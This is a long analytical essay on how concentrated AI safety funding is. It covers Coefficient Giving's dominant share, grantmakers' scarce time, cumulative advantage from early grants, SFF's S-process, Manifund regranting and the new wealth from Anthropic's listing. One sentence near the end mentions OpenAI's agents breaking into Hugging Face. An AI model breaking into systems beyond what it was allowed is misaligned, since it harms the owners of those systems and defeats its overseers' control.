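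Neither laboratory now gets more than half its money from the large funder, but their budgets have become less equal. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 0.68; it would have been 0.50 if the funder had been free to even out the budgets. The small laboratory has also turned away $3 million that it could have used. In practice, a funder in this position might instead look for a recipient without a limit, such as a new organisation with no other donors yet.

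Whether a limit on one funder's share is worth the money it would turn away depends on the recipient. A policy group may gain influence if no single donor dominates its funding, and any group is safer if it can survive losing a funder. A small research lab whose results other people can check has less reason to refuse money, especially if it would otherwise stay too small to do the work.

A recipient that does set a limit should apply it to donors instead of grantmakers. A group that gets 40% of its budget from Coefficient and 20% from SFF appears to keep both below half. But if all of the Coefficient money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, and half of the SFF money came from Moskovitz, the couple would supply 50% of the group's budget.

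## Grantmakers' time, personal networks and renewals

A small group with no other donors also has to get a grantmaker's attention. Few people investigate AI safety grants, and most of them could give out far more money in the same time by renewing a grant to an organisation they already know.

A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide work on AI safety grantmaking, and called the figure a low-confidence guess. Manifund counts about 140 staff at the 13 funders and grantmakers in its table, but that includes people in operations and communications. Those 13 are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026, which is about $13 million per person using Manifund's count, or $31–62 million using the former grantmaker's estimate.

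### Why scarce time favours large renewals

An investigator considering a $50,000 proposal from strangers has to learn who they are, what they would do with the money and what could go wrong. The investigator already knows much of this about a past recipient, and Coefficient often skips its first approval stage for a renewal of about the same size as the previous grant.

If money is the limit, a grantmaker should choose the grants that do the most good per dollar. If time is the limit, good per hour matters more. Let G be the size of a grant, h the hours it takes to investigate, and v the good each dollar does compared with keeping it for a later grant. The gain per hour is then

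G(v − 1) / h

Suppose a $50,000 grant to a stranger takes 40 hours to investigate and does three times as much good per dollar as saving the money. A $5 million renewal takes 50 hours and does only 10% more good per dollar than saving the money. The small grant then gains the equivalent of $2,500 in saved money per hour of investigation, and the renewal gains $10,000. These numbers are invented to show how strong the effect can be. The stranger's project would have to do nine times as much good per dollar as saved money to match the renewal. The small grant would also rank higher if its investigation took only five hours, which is roughly how long fast small-grant programmes take.

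The table below divides Manifund's figures for 2025 by its staff estimates.

| Grantmaker | Staff | Grants | Average grant | Grants per staff member | Money per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 75 | 232 | $1.8m | 3 | $5.5m |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | 27 | $370,000 | 14 | $5.0m |
| SFF | 10 | 88 | $390,000 | 9 | $3.4m |
| Manifund | 2 | 144 | $41,000 | 72 | $3.0m |

These ratios are rough because the estimates of staff numbers date from November 2026. Coefficient's 75 staff are 43 people on AI-focused teams plus a share of its support staff. Counting only the 43 gives about five grants and $9.5 million per person.

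Coefficient's average grant was 43 times as large as Manifund's, but Coefficient distributed less than twice as much money per staff member. Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can process many smaller grants with few employees because regrantors, donors and part-time evaluators outside their staff do most of the evaluation. A funder can therefore make small grants without a large staff if it delegates the decisions or investigates less.

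Coefficient has mostly kept the decisions with its own staff. If it made 232 grants again in 2026, its average grant would have to rise from $1.8 million to $4.3 million for the total to reach $1 billion. With grants of Manifund's average size, reaching that total would take about 24,000 grants and, at three grants per person, nearly 8,000 staff.

Outside evaluators run short of time too. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had worked well beyond the required hours in SFF's 2024 and 2025 rounds but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on heuristics. An applicant's reputation is an obvious heuristic, but evaluators can't use it for applicants they have never heard of.

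### From reading applications to recruiting founders

In May 2026 Coefficient described three ways its AI teams find grants. They respond to proposals, often reshaping them first. They renew past grants, focusing on expanding the best performers. They also recruit founders for organisations they have designed, such as a scorecard project for AI companies.

Creating organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two methods. Coefficient still moved towards it, and even closed its AI governance call, because it had received no good applications to fill some important gaps. This is some evidence against the idea that busy grantmakers simply renew familiar grants, although staff choose whom to approach when they create organisations.

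The former grantmaker said that proposals that might have deserved funding had regularly waited too long or been turned down because nobody had time to assess them. He had a reason to stress the shortage, since he was encouraging people to become grantmakers, but the growth figures support his claim. By his count, Coefficient's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26–36% a year. Coefficient's AI safety commitments more than doubled in 2025 alone.

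Hiring doesn't quickly solve the problem. A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, but the organisation often hires fewer people than it planned to. Recent graduates can do the job, and several have, but they need experienced managers, who are scarcer.

A writer who has evaluated grants for SFF challenged this account. SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. He asked why Coefficient can't do the same if this works, and why SFF should continue if it doesn't.

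Coefficient replied that SFF's evaluators respond to applications, while much of its own staff's time goes into strategy and finding founders. It also said a good group might still need money because it wants other donors, its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, it has found new uses for money since its last grant, or it is waiting for a renewal investigation. The last two reasons come from the staff shortage, which therefore delays grants to known recipients as well as to groups Coefficient doesn't know. The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a funder whose money would otherwise sit in an account for a year could give some of it to temporary evaluators to allocate, even if they made somewhat worse decisions.

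### Who gained from the changes of 2026

By September 2026, Coefficient Giving required only one further sign-off for a typical grant and had removed other steps, especially for grants "clearly above our bar". This probably helps known recipients most, because a long record makes a strong case easier to recognise, though applicants the grantmakers don't know also have fewer people to persuade.

Existing recipients gained most clearly from larger renewals, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. The Epoch renewal is worth $22.7 million a year, at least 2.7 times the average of the previous four years, and should let Epoch roughly triple its capacity.

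Stan had described Redwood as running on a $36 million grant days before Coefficient publicised the larger figure. The $36 million could be an earlier award or about one year of the new one, so adding the two together without checking could count the same money twice.

New organisations also received large sums, but the people behind Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute already had established reputations. Resolution's leader had been chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, and Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Approving a grant in 12 days, as happened with Tsimerman's, is much easier to justify when the applicant's ability isn't in doubt.

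Less famous people may benefit indirectly. Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute aims to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January and to have 30–100 by September 2027, according to *Open Thread 451*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Many of them may never have applied for an AI safety grant. But the institute will choose them, so one decision at Coefficient could determine where dozens of people begin their careers.

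Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched on 9 September, is the change most clearly aimed at newcomers. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9–18 months, $2–20 million to launch an organisation, and $20 million to over $200 million to expand one. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that individuals can get development funding before setting up a legal entity, and that founders may propose ideas that aren't on Coefficient's list.

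Tailwind still has features that favour people with track records or connections. Existing organisations can apply to start a new team. Especially strong candidates may go straight to a pitch meeting, while other applicants may get no answer. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* also describes talent scouts, direct outreach and a bounty for referring successful founders. Scouts can extend Coefficient's reach, but only if they know people its staff don't.

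A first Tailwind grant also makes a second one easier to get. A founder whose early work goes well can ask for the next level of funding within three months, and by then somebody at Coefficient will know the project. The newcomers Tailwind funds therefore gain an advantage over people who apply later.

### Do early grants breed later ones?

The best evidence that one grant leads to another comes from a Dutch science programme that gives promising researchers a €250,000 grant soon after their PhD. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied it in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of past success to bring more success, whatever a person's ability.

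People who win grants may do better later simply because they were better to begin with, so Bol and colleagues used the programme's strict cut-off to isolate the grant's effect. Reviewers ranked the applicants, and everyone above a line won. Applicants just above the line had almost the same scores as those just below it, so which of them won was close to chance. If their later careers differ, the grant is the likely cause.

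Of the applicants who narrowly won the first grant, 26% later received a mid-career grant from the same programme, compared with 10% of those who narrowly missed it. Excluding the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much as the others from four major grant competitions over the next eight years, a difference of about €180,000. They had a 28% chance of becoming a full professor, compared with 19% for those who narrowly missed. There was no similar jump between neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list.

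Narrow losers were less likely to win the mid-career grant partly because fewer of them applied (40%, compared with 59% of narrow winners). They were no more likely to have left academia or the country. Among those who applied, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. The difference in applications therefore explains between 30% and 52% of the gap in success, depending on whether the extra applicants are assumed to succeed at the losers' rate or the winners' rate.

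Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost almost nothing. AI safety funders often don't do this. The Alignment Project, for example, gave rejected applicants no individual feedback. A promising researcher may conclude from silence that the funder thought their work was hopeless, when the funder ran out of time or money just before reaching their application.

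Alternatively, funders may renew grants because the recipients have proved themselves. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that real differences in quality should lead to some repeat funding, but suggests that the effect is larger than those differences justify. In the Dutch data, publications and citations didn't jump at the funding cutoff, so better measured output can't explain the narrow winners' later success. Those winners may still have had time to write better proposals.

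The result also applies only to applicants near the funding line. The €180,000 gap is 40% of the €450,000 difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants, so ability could still matter a lot. A British study of medical researchers, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, likewise found that an early grant brought more research income but no other overall difference in academic output. But women who won a grant gained more citations and influence than women who didn't, so early grants can also improve the work.

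AI safety funders have another reason to favour past recipients over equally good groups they don't know. Coefficient gets private information about the groups it funds and has watched their work for years, so it can be confident that they are good, while funding an unfamiliar group remains a risk. Renewing a grant is then sensible, but it is little evidence that an unfamiliar group would have done worse.

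To separate these explanations, a researcher would need records of both successful and rejected applicants, including the evaluators' original scores, how the funder heard of each project, how long each investigation took, and all later applications and grants. Experts would then judge the applicants' later work without knowing who had won the first grant. If applicants who narrowly won or lost did equally good work but the winners kept getting more money, that would point to cumulative advantage. If the winners did better work, the first grant might have caused the improvement, so the researcher would also need to compare their later success with that of unfunded people whose work was equally good.

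The study would have to include applicants who gave up after being rejected. *Early-career setback and future career impact* describes how an early failure may screen out less determined researchers, so those who apply again could be unusually strong. Individual researchers are easier to study than organisations, because an AI safety organisation may never form if it does not get its first grant, which leaves no later work to judge.

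The Long-Term Future Fund might have suitable records. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average passed a threshold. That threshold was 2.9 at one point, up from between 2.0 and 2.5, so an applicant who averaged 2.7 could have been funded in one period and rejected in another. Detecting a difference as large as the Dutch one (26% against 10%) would take about 87 people on each side of the threshold. The fund made 823 grants before it closed, so it probably had enough applicants near the threshold, if its managers kept the scores. The Alignment Project's 60 winners and 41 rejected finalists are too few, and their later careers have barely begun.

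### Referrals, location and shared circles

Manifund's public comments sometimes show how a grant began. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gave $200,000 of the $365,000 that the group Forethought had raised on the site, and wrote that he had asked it to apply. Another researcher, Ethan Perez, gave $100,000 and said Forethought's work had strongly influenced his own. Outsiders can see these connections but can't tell from them whether Forethought was a poor choice, since a researcher who uses a group's work is well placed to judge it. Equally good groups whose work neither man had come across are at a disadvantage.

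Donors without professional staff may rely even more on personal ties. Oliver Habryka, whom Zvi quotes, says many ask relatives or trusted old friends to manage their giving. Habryka was promoting Lightcone Commons as the alternative, but his account is plausible because donors who can't judge applicants can still choose someone they trust, even if that person may know nobody in the field.

A stronger complaint came in 2025 from the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group that Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund had all declined to fund. He looked up the grantmaking staff of five funders and found nobody with grantmaking experience outside the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. He also argued that grantmakers' friendly ties with researchers might bias them towards research over lobbying, and called for written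 scoring criteria.

He had lost the grants he was writing about, and the biographies he used may be incomplete. A narrow range of career experience also doesn't prove favouritism. Open Philanthropy gave reasons for its rejection, including doubts about the group's political skill and a shortage of money for lobbying, but no scores. One grantmaker told him that applicants might game fixed targets, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund deliberately used people with different principles, so it had no single set of criteria.

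Written criteria would make decisions easier to check, but they wouldn't necessarily help applicants whom grantmakers don't know. Open Philanthropy's published criteria for AI governance already included an applicant's track record, and a scoring system that gave points for it would preserve the advantage of established applicants. Connections don't always help, either. Another of the fund's managers had worked at CAIP until the month before the rejection, and thought political advocacy was unpromising.

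Where applicants live also matters, sometimes by design. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, offers grants, computing and offices through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme, and prioritises people who will work in person at its San Francisco or Berlin hub. Tsimerman's institute is hiring in the San Francisco area. Working in these places lets researchers meet often, but it also helps those who can move there meet funders. Coefficient can generally support Tailwind founders in other countries, though payment may take longer and involve extra requirements.

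In China, the obstacle to funding is largely legal. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work there has almost no money, although the country has 539 billionaires and people who would like to do the work full-time. It attributes this to rules that require charities to register, accept government supervision and operate under Communist Party leadership. A grantmaker with more Chinese contacts would find more people to fund, but the organisations that might employ those people would still face these restrictions.

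## Ways to spread the money, and whether it should be spread

A field can spread its funding by finding more donors or by letting more people choose the grants. AI safety funders have mostly tried the second, but the money still comes from a few fortunes. Some people argue that neither change would help.

### The case for a few large funders

Research projects probably differ enormously in value. If one in a hundred will achieve more than the other 99 combined, an even split wastes most of the money, and a funder who can recognise the best project early should give it as much as it can use. If nobody can recognise it early, the same inequality is a reason to make many small grants first, then large ones to the projects that work.

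Some work needs a large budget from the start. Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, part of it conditional. The same amount would pay for about 5,300 grants of $30,000, but 5,300 people working separately couldn't do the job of one laboratory with its own engineers and computing. A founder with one large funder also writes one application instead of ten.

A bad project also has more chances to be funded when there are more funders. Suppose a project would do harm, perhaps by publishing a dangerous method, and each funder has a 10% chance of missing this. A single funder will pay for it 10% of the time. If there are five funders who judge independently, and any of them can fund the project alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

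By similar arithmetic, having more funders is better when the main risk is that a good project gets nothing. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it, two independent funders will both reject it only 9% of the time. Most failed research grants do little damage beyond the wasted money, so missing good projects seems the bigger problem there. Political campaigns and research with dangerous uses are different, because one careless group can hurt everyone else.

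### What a dominant funder can get wrong

Coefficient Giving was slow to expand technical research in 2024, and AISTOF partly filled the gap. Coefficient cited this example in 2025 when it appealed for more AI safety donors.

Smaller donors can make a blind spot worse by deferring to Coefficient. If they assume it has looked carefully at everyone, a group it rejects will look bad to them, even if Coefficient said no for lack of time. Several donors then appear to agree when only one has investigated.

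A shared donor also makes a field easier to attack. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion column on the conservative site The Blaze, connects the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism to Anthropic through Dustin Moskovitz, who invested early in the company and helps fund the centre. Three Manifund regrantors gave Tarbell $28,000 in June 2026, but more donors would only partly protect it, because a critic can still name the most famous one.

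In political advocacy, even money from new donors may end up with a few organizations. Anton Leicht's *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay, predicts that only a handful of Washington groups will be able to use much of the money that newly rich AI company employees want to spend on policy. Few others have the lobbyists, political action committees and reputation to do so.

Leicht worries that these groups share one strategy. His main example is a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would have set federal safety rules for the most advanced AI while overriding many state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks other politicians who care about safety may now hesitate to propose a compromise.

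Leicht admits he liked the bill and that it would probably have failed anyway. The groups he criticises may be right that waiting will bring a better law, and rival safety groups could undo each other's work. His point about the shortage of organisations is stronger, because a donor who prefers a different strategy can't fund a group that doesn't exist. Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026) that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which appears to belong to the network Leicht describes. Leicht therefore wants people to start new groups before the money arrives.

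A large funder can also disappear. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, backed the FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022. The fund reported that by the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million across all its causes. Its staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

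Some recipients lost money they had planned around, and others had to worry about money they had already received. The managers of the bankrupt company later sought to investigate $6.5 million in payments to the Center for AI Safety. The Alignment Research Center, a technical safety nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million grant. People who had left other jobs to start AI safety projects had to compete for a smaller pool of money.

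A few months earlier, the Future Fund's money would have made the field look less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Concentration measures don't account for how reliable each dollar is, so they didn't reveal the risk. Cameron Meyer Shorb, the head of Wild Animal Initiative, says effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Resolution's only funder is Coefficient, which suggests that not everyone can act on that lesson.

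### The S-process and Lightcone Commons

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses its S-process to combine several people's judgements without putting each grant to a vote. In a simplified example, a funder has $400,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. They score how much good each additional $100,000 would do at a laboratory, a think tank and a training course. The laboratory and the think tank can each use $200,000, and the training course can use $100,000.

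| Next $100,000 | Ana's score | Ben's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Laboratory, second | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Think tank, first | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Think tank, second | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Training course | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |

The evaluators take turns giving $100,000 where they think it will do the most good, given what both have already spent. Ana starts with the laboratory and Ben with the think tank. Ana then funds the course, which she rates at 7, rather than giving the laboratory another $100,000, which she rates at 6. Ben gives the think tank a second $100,000. The think tank ends up with $200,000 and the other two with $100,000 each.

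If the funder had followed the average scores, the laboratory and the think tank would have received $200,000 each and the course nothing. Taking turns lets Ana support a project that Ben thinks is worthless. If the funder trusts Ana more and gives her three of the four turns, the laboratory gets a second $100,000 that would otherwise have gone to the think tank.

SFF's real calculation uses curves instead of $100,000 steps. It also includes a simulated average of all the evaluators, so a project that everybody likes a little can still get money. The evaluators can correct mistakes when they talk before the final calculation, but Ana can also decide to drop the course because Ben sounds confident. Publishing the scores before and after the discussion would show how often this happens.

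Manifund reports that SFF has, by its own count, organised about $216 million in gifts and grants. The method can therefore handle large sums, though the evaluators struggled with the number of applications in 2026. It is harder to know whether they choose better than one good grantmaker. A fair test would give the same applications to an experienced grantmaker working alone and compare the two sets of choices some years later.

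Speculation Grants let projects get money without waiting for a funding round. The roughly 40 people who make the grants have a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Each can back a project that the others would ignore. But Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses who gets a budget, so people they don't know are unlikely to be chosen.

Lightcone Commons, Oliver Habryka's version of the S-process, is meant to reduce the work for everyone. It imports applications that people have already written for Manifund or grantmaking.ai. It also gives some people a budget for immediate grants, then repays them from the next round's first allocation to the same project. Habryka hopes to run a round every month and cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

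Funders pay up to 5% on top of their grants, including 2% for the evaluators. Lightcone Commons expects $45 million from its first round, so the evaluators would earn at most $900,000, or $60,000 each if all fifteen shared it equally. Paying them may ease the shortage of grantmakers' time. But Zvi Mowshowitz evaluates for both Lightcone Commons and SFF, and Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both, so applicants rejected by SFF will encounter some of the same opinions at Lightcone Commons.

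### Regranting and the Timaeus grant

Manifund's regrantors each decide alone how to spend a share of donors' money, and they often post their reasons publicly. For 2026, Manifund proposed starting budgets of $50,000 to $200,000 for regrantors. It asks donors to contribute 5% towards its running costs.

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible, because a regrantor can start with the one or two excellent projects they know about, while a professional has already funded the obvious choices. The advantage should shrink as a regrantor's budget grows.

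By June 2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants, totaling $5.1 million, to 201 projects. Letting more people decide didn't spread the money evenly. Five projects received 43% of the $2.0 million that regrantors gave between April 2025 and June 2026, while the top five in SFF's 2025 round received 23.6%. Forethought's $365,000 came from five regrantors. Regrantors can read one another's comments, so their decisions may not be independent.

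Regranting helped at least one organisation that had trouble raising money elsewhere. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure $135,000, and two of them mentioned its difficulty getting money from the usual funders.

Manifund's best-known success is its $143,000 for Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution. Treating that first grant like shares in a start-up, Manifund calculates that its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that all its regranting had cost.

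The result depends on the terms of Coefficient's grant. If Resolution receives only the unconditional $108 million, the same calculation gives about $5.1 million, slightly less than the cost of the programme. A large grant is also a sign of a funder's confidence, which may be wrong, so it can't replace research results.

In its figure, Manifund also credits the four regrantors with nearly 5% of the Resolution grant. Nobody can say how much Coefficient would have given Geoffrey Irving's new organisation without Timaeus, or whether somebody else would have paid for Timaeus to start. If another funder would have stepped in a month later, the regrantors' money only let Timaeus start a month sooner.

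Judging the programme by its successes also creates a selection problem. If the regrantors had chosen carelessly and each of the 201 projects still had a 2% chance of attracting a huge grant later, the chance of at least one such success would be 98%. Manifund picked its examples after seeing how they turned out, with help from a ranking it asked Claude to produce. One example, Apollo Research, had raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF before Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000.

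One real hit can still justify a hundred failures, as Manifund says, but that argument depends on measuring the hit well. A better test would compare every regrant from 2023 with small grants that professionals made in the same months, using a measure of success chosen before looking at the results. Manifund publishes all its regrants, so outsiders already have half the data.

### Open rounds and small grants

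An open round lets people apply without knowing a regrantor. The grantmaking.ai project, which Manifund hosts, closed a $1 million round in July 2026, funded by a single donor, Anton Makiievskyi. It offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for work on existential risk from AI. Of 581 applications, the organisers screened out 143 and reviewers endorsed 91. Grants went to 33 applicants and averaged $30,303. The success rate was 5.7%, lower than the upper estimate of 7.5% for Britain's Alignment Project.

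If all 33 winners had a reviewer's endorsement, 58 other endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the same average amount would have cost about $1.8 million. Money seems to have been scarcer here than reviewers' time, the reverse of what Coefficient reports. But endorsing a project is easier than paying for it, because a reviewer can endorse one without giving up another. The organisers had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well, and they hadn't announced a second round by 1 November.

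BlueDot Impact makes many more small grants. An application for one of its Rapid Grants, worth up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. For a career transition grant, worth up to $200,000, the application takes about 45 minutes and the decision 12 days. Quick decisions suit first grants because a mistake loses little money and a good recipient can apply again with results to show. But over a third of BlueDot's money came from Coefficient, so BlueDot adds a new group of decision-makers more than a new source of money.

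The Long-Term Future Fund, which took donations from anyone, used to serve many of the same applicants. Through 2024 it gave $5–6 million a year in 100–200 grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000 each. Its public database, which has gaps, lists only 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025 and 13 worth $0.69 million for 2026.

EA Funds, which ran the fund, closed it in August 2026. The fund's departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-related work. This explanation is plausible, because a small-grants fund that struggles to pay individuals has lost much of its purpose, but it may not account for the whole decline.

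The fund is spending its last $3.7 million. About $2.8 million will go to people who had already applied and to longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million will help start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has one full-time employee and had published no grants by 1 November. Several of the old fund's managers plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and another small fund. Applicants have therefore lost one separate place to apply, and some of the same people will assess their applications elsewhere.

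| Method | Money | Who chooses | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF's S-process, 2026 main round | $63.13m recommended | 12 evaluators, with the funders setting how far to trust each | Six to eight months |
| SFF's Speculation Grants | About $20m in budgets | About 40 people with their own budgets | Faster than a round |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | About $45m expected | 15 evaluators and the funders | About two months planned |
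| Manifund's regranting, to June 2026 | $5.1m | 22 regrantors, each alone | Days |
| grantmaking.ai, first round | $1m | Reviewers, with one donor's money | Weeks, by design |
| BlueDot, to November 2026 | $9.15m | BlueDot's staff | 5–12 days on average |

SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund account for about 7% of the $1.85 billion in Manifund's table of expected 2026 giving. Doubling all five with money from new donors would lower Coefficient's share only from 54% to 50%. These programmes can give newcomers a first chance at funding, but a much larger drop in Coefficient's share would have to come from new fortunes.

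### New fortunes from AI companies

Shareholders of AI companies could supply far more. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger estimated that new giving would be about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. He used a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year gives $37 billion.

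The $40 billion estimate covers every cause and equals about 6% of the $617.2 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). If AI safety received 5% of it, the field would gain $2 billion a year, more than it expects in total in 2026. But other causes are already seeking donations from the same people. A campaign for farm animals raised $2.3 million, and its organisers held dinners at AI companies to interest employees in the cause.

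Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue. OpenAI hadn't listed by then, so only half of the condition behind Berger's estimate had been met. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) described OpenAI as the next major listing to watch.

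The money will take longer to arrive. Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, but hasn't announced when the fund will give anything away. About half of its employees take part in a donation programme in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

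The seven co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. They may have to wait up to a year to sell. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. A safety group that hired staff because of these pledges would take the same kind of risk as the people who relied on FTX.

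All these sums depend on the share price. TechCrunch valued the company fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching shares together at about $156 billion when the stock traded near $95. Canelakes repeated the calculation two trading days later, at $87.64, and got $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on AI companies' valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee that helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face. A crash in AI share prices would threaten all the funding of a group supported by Moskovitz and Tuna, Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation, even though the group would look well diversified.

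Donors can reduce this danger by selling shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere. FTX's grantees had no such protection, since the money they were promised depended on a company that turned out to be insolvent. Even if donors diversify, the money could take years to reach anyone, because many employees will probably put their gifts in donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement.

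Donors who keep their shares will also have the same conflict of interest over AI policy as Moskovitz and Tuna. Even in technical research, a donor's employer may influence which problems seem important.

AI businesses are also giving directly. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing resources, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which sells AI training data, committed $5 million in September and limited it to institutions in the United States and Britain. Both gifts add to the number of funders, but researchers can't use Nvidia's to pay salaries.

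### More donors with the same advisers

If half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees each chose their own grants, AI safety would have more independent funders than it has ever had, but few of them will have the time. Shorb told the Associated Press that relationships with philanthropic advisers may matter more to his charity than its contacts with employees, so at least one charity already expects advisers to influence where the money goes.

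Coefficient is likely to be one of the main advisers. It offers free advice to major donors, and in October it appointed a managing director to expand that work. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role.

Coefficient's work with outside donors has mostly been in fields other than AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that these donors gave more than $300 million on its recommendations over about two years, mainly for global health. This makes it less likely that outside donors supplied a full fifth of Coefficient's AI safety money, and more likely that Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the field is nearer 56% than 45%.

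New donors could change that share without changing who makes the decisions. Suppose they give AI safety $1.2 billion a year, or 3% of Berger's $40 billion, on top of the expected 2026 total. If none of it passes through Coefficient, Coefficient's share falls from 54% to 33%. If half of it follows Coefficient's advice, Coefficient's staff still influence 52% of the money, almost as much as before.

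Statistics gives a rough way to count independent opinions. Let ρ be the average correlation between donors' mistakes, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if everyone makes the same ones. If the donors are equally accurate, averaging the judgements of n of them is as reliable as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. With 20 donors and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.9. Adding thousands more donors would never raise it above 2. With a correlation of 0.1, the same 20 donors would be worth about seven independent ones, so finding advisers who disagree can help more than finding further donors.

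Nobody knows the real correlation. Donors who share an adviser can still reject the advice. People also carry their views from one funder to another. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease, and Michael Belinsky, who had run Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, joined the foundation in July 2026. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and also evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons.

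Outsiders could check how independently donors choose grants by comparing their grant lists. The formula for recipient turnover works here too, with two donors in place of two years, and a result near 0 would mean the donors had made almost the same choices. Donors might agree only because they had both found the best groups, so outsiders would need to compare pairs who share an adviser with pairs who don't. Individual donors would have to publish their grants and name their advisers, and gifts from a donor-advised fund can be anonymous.
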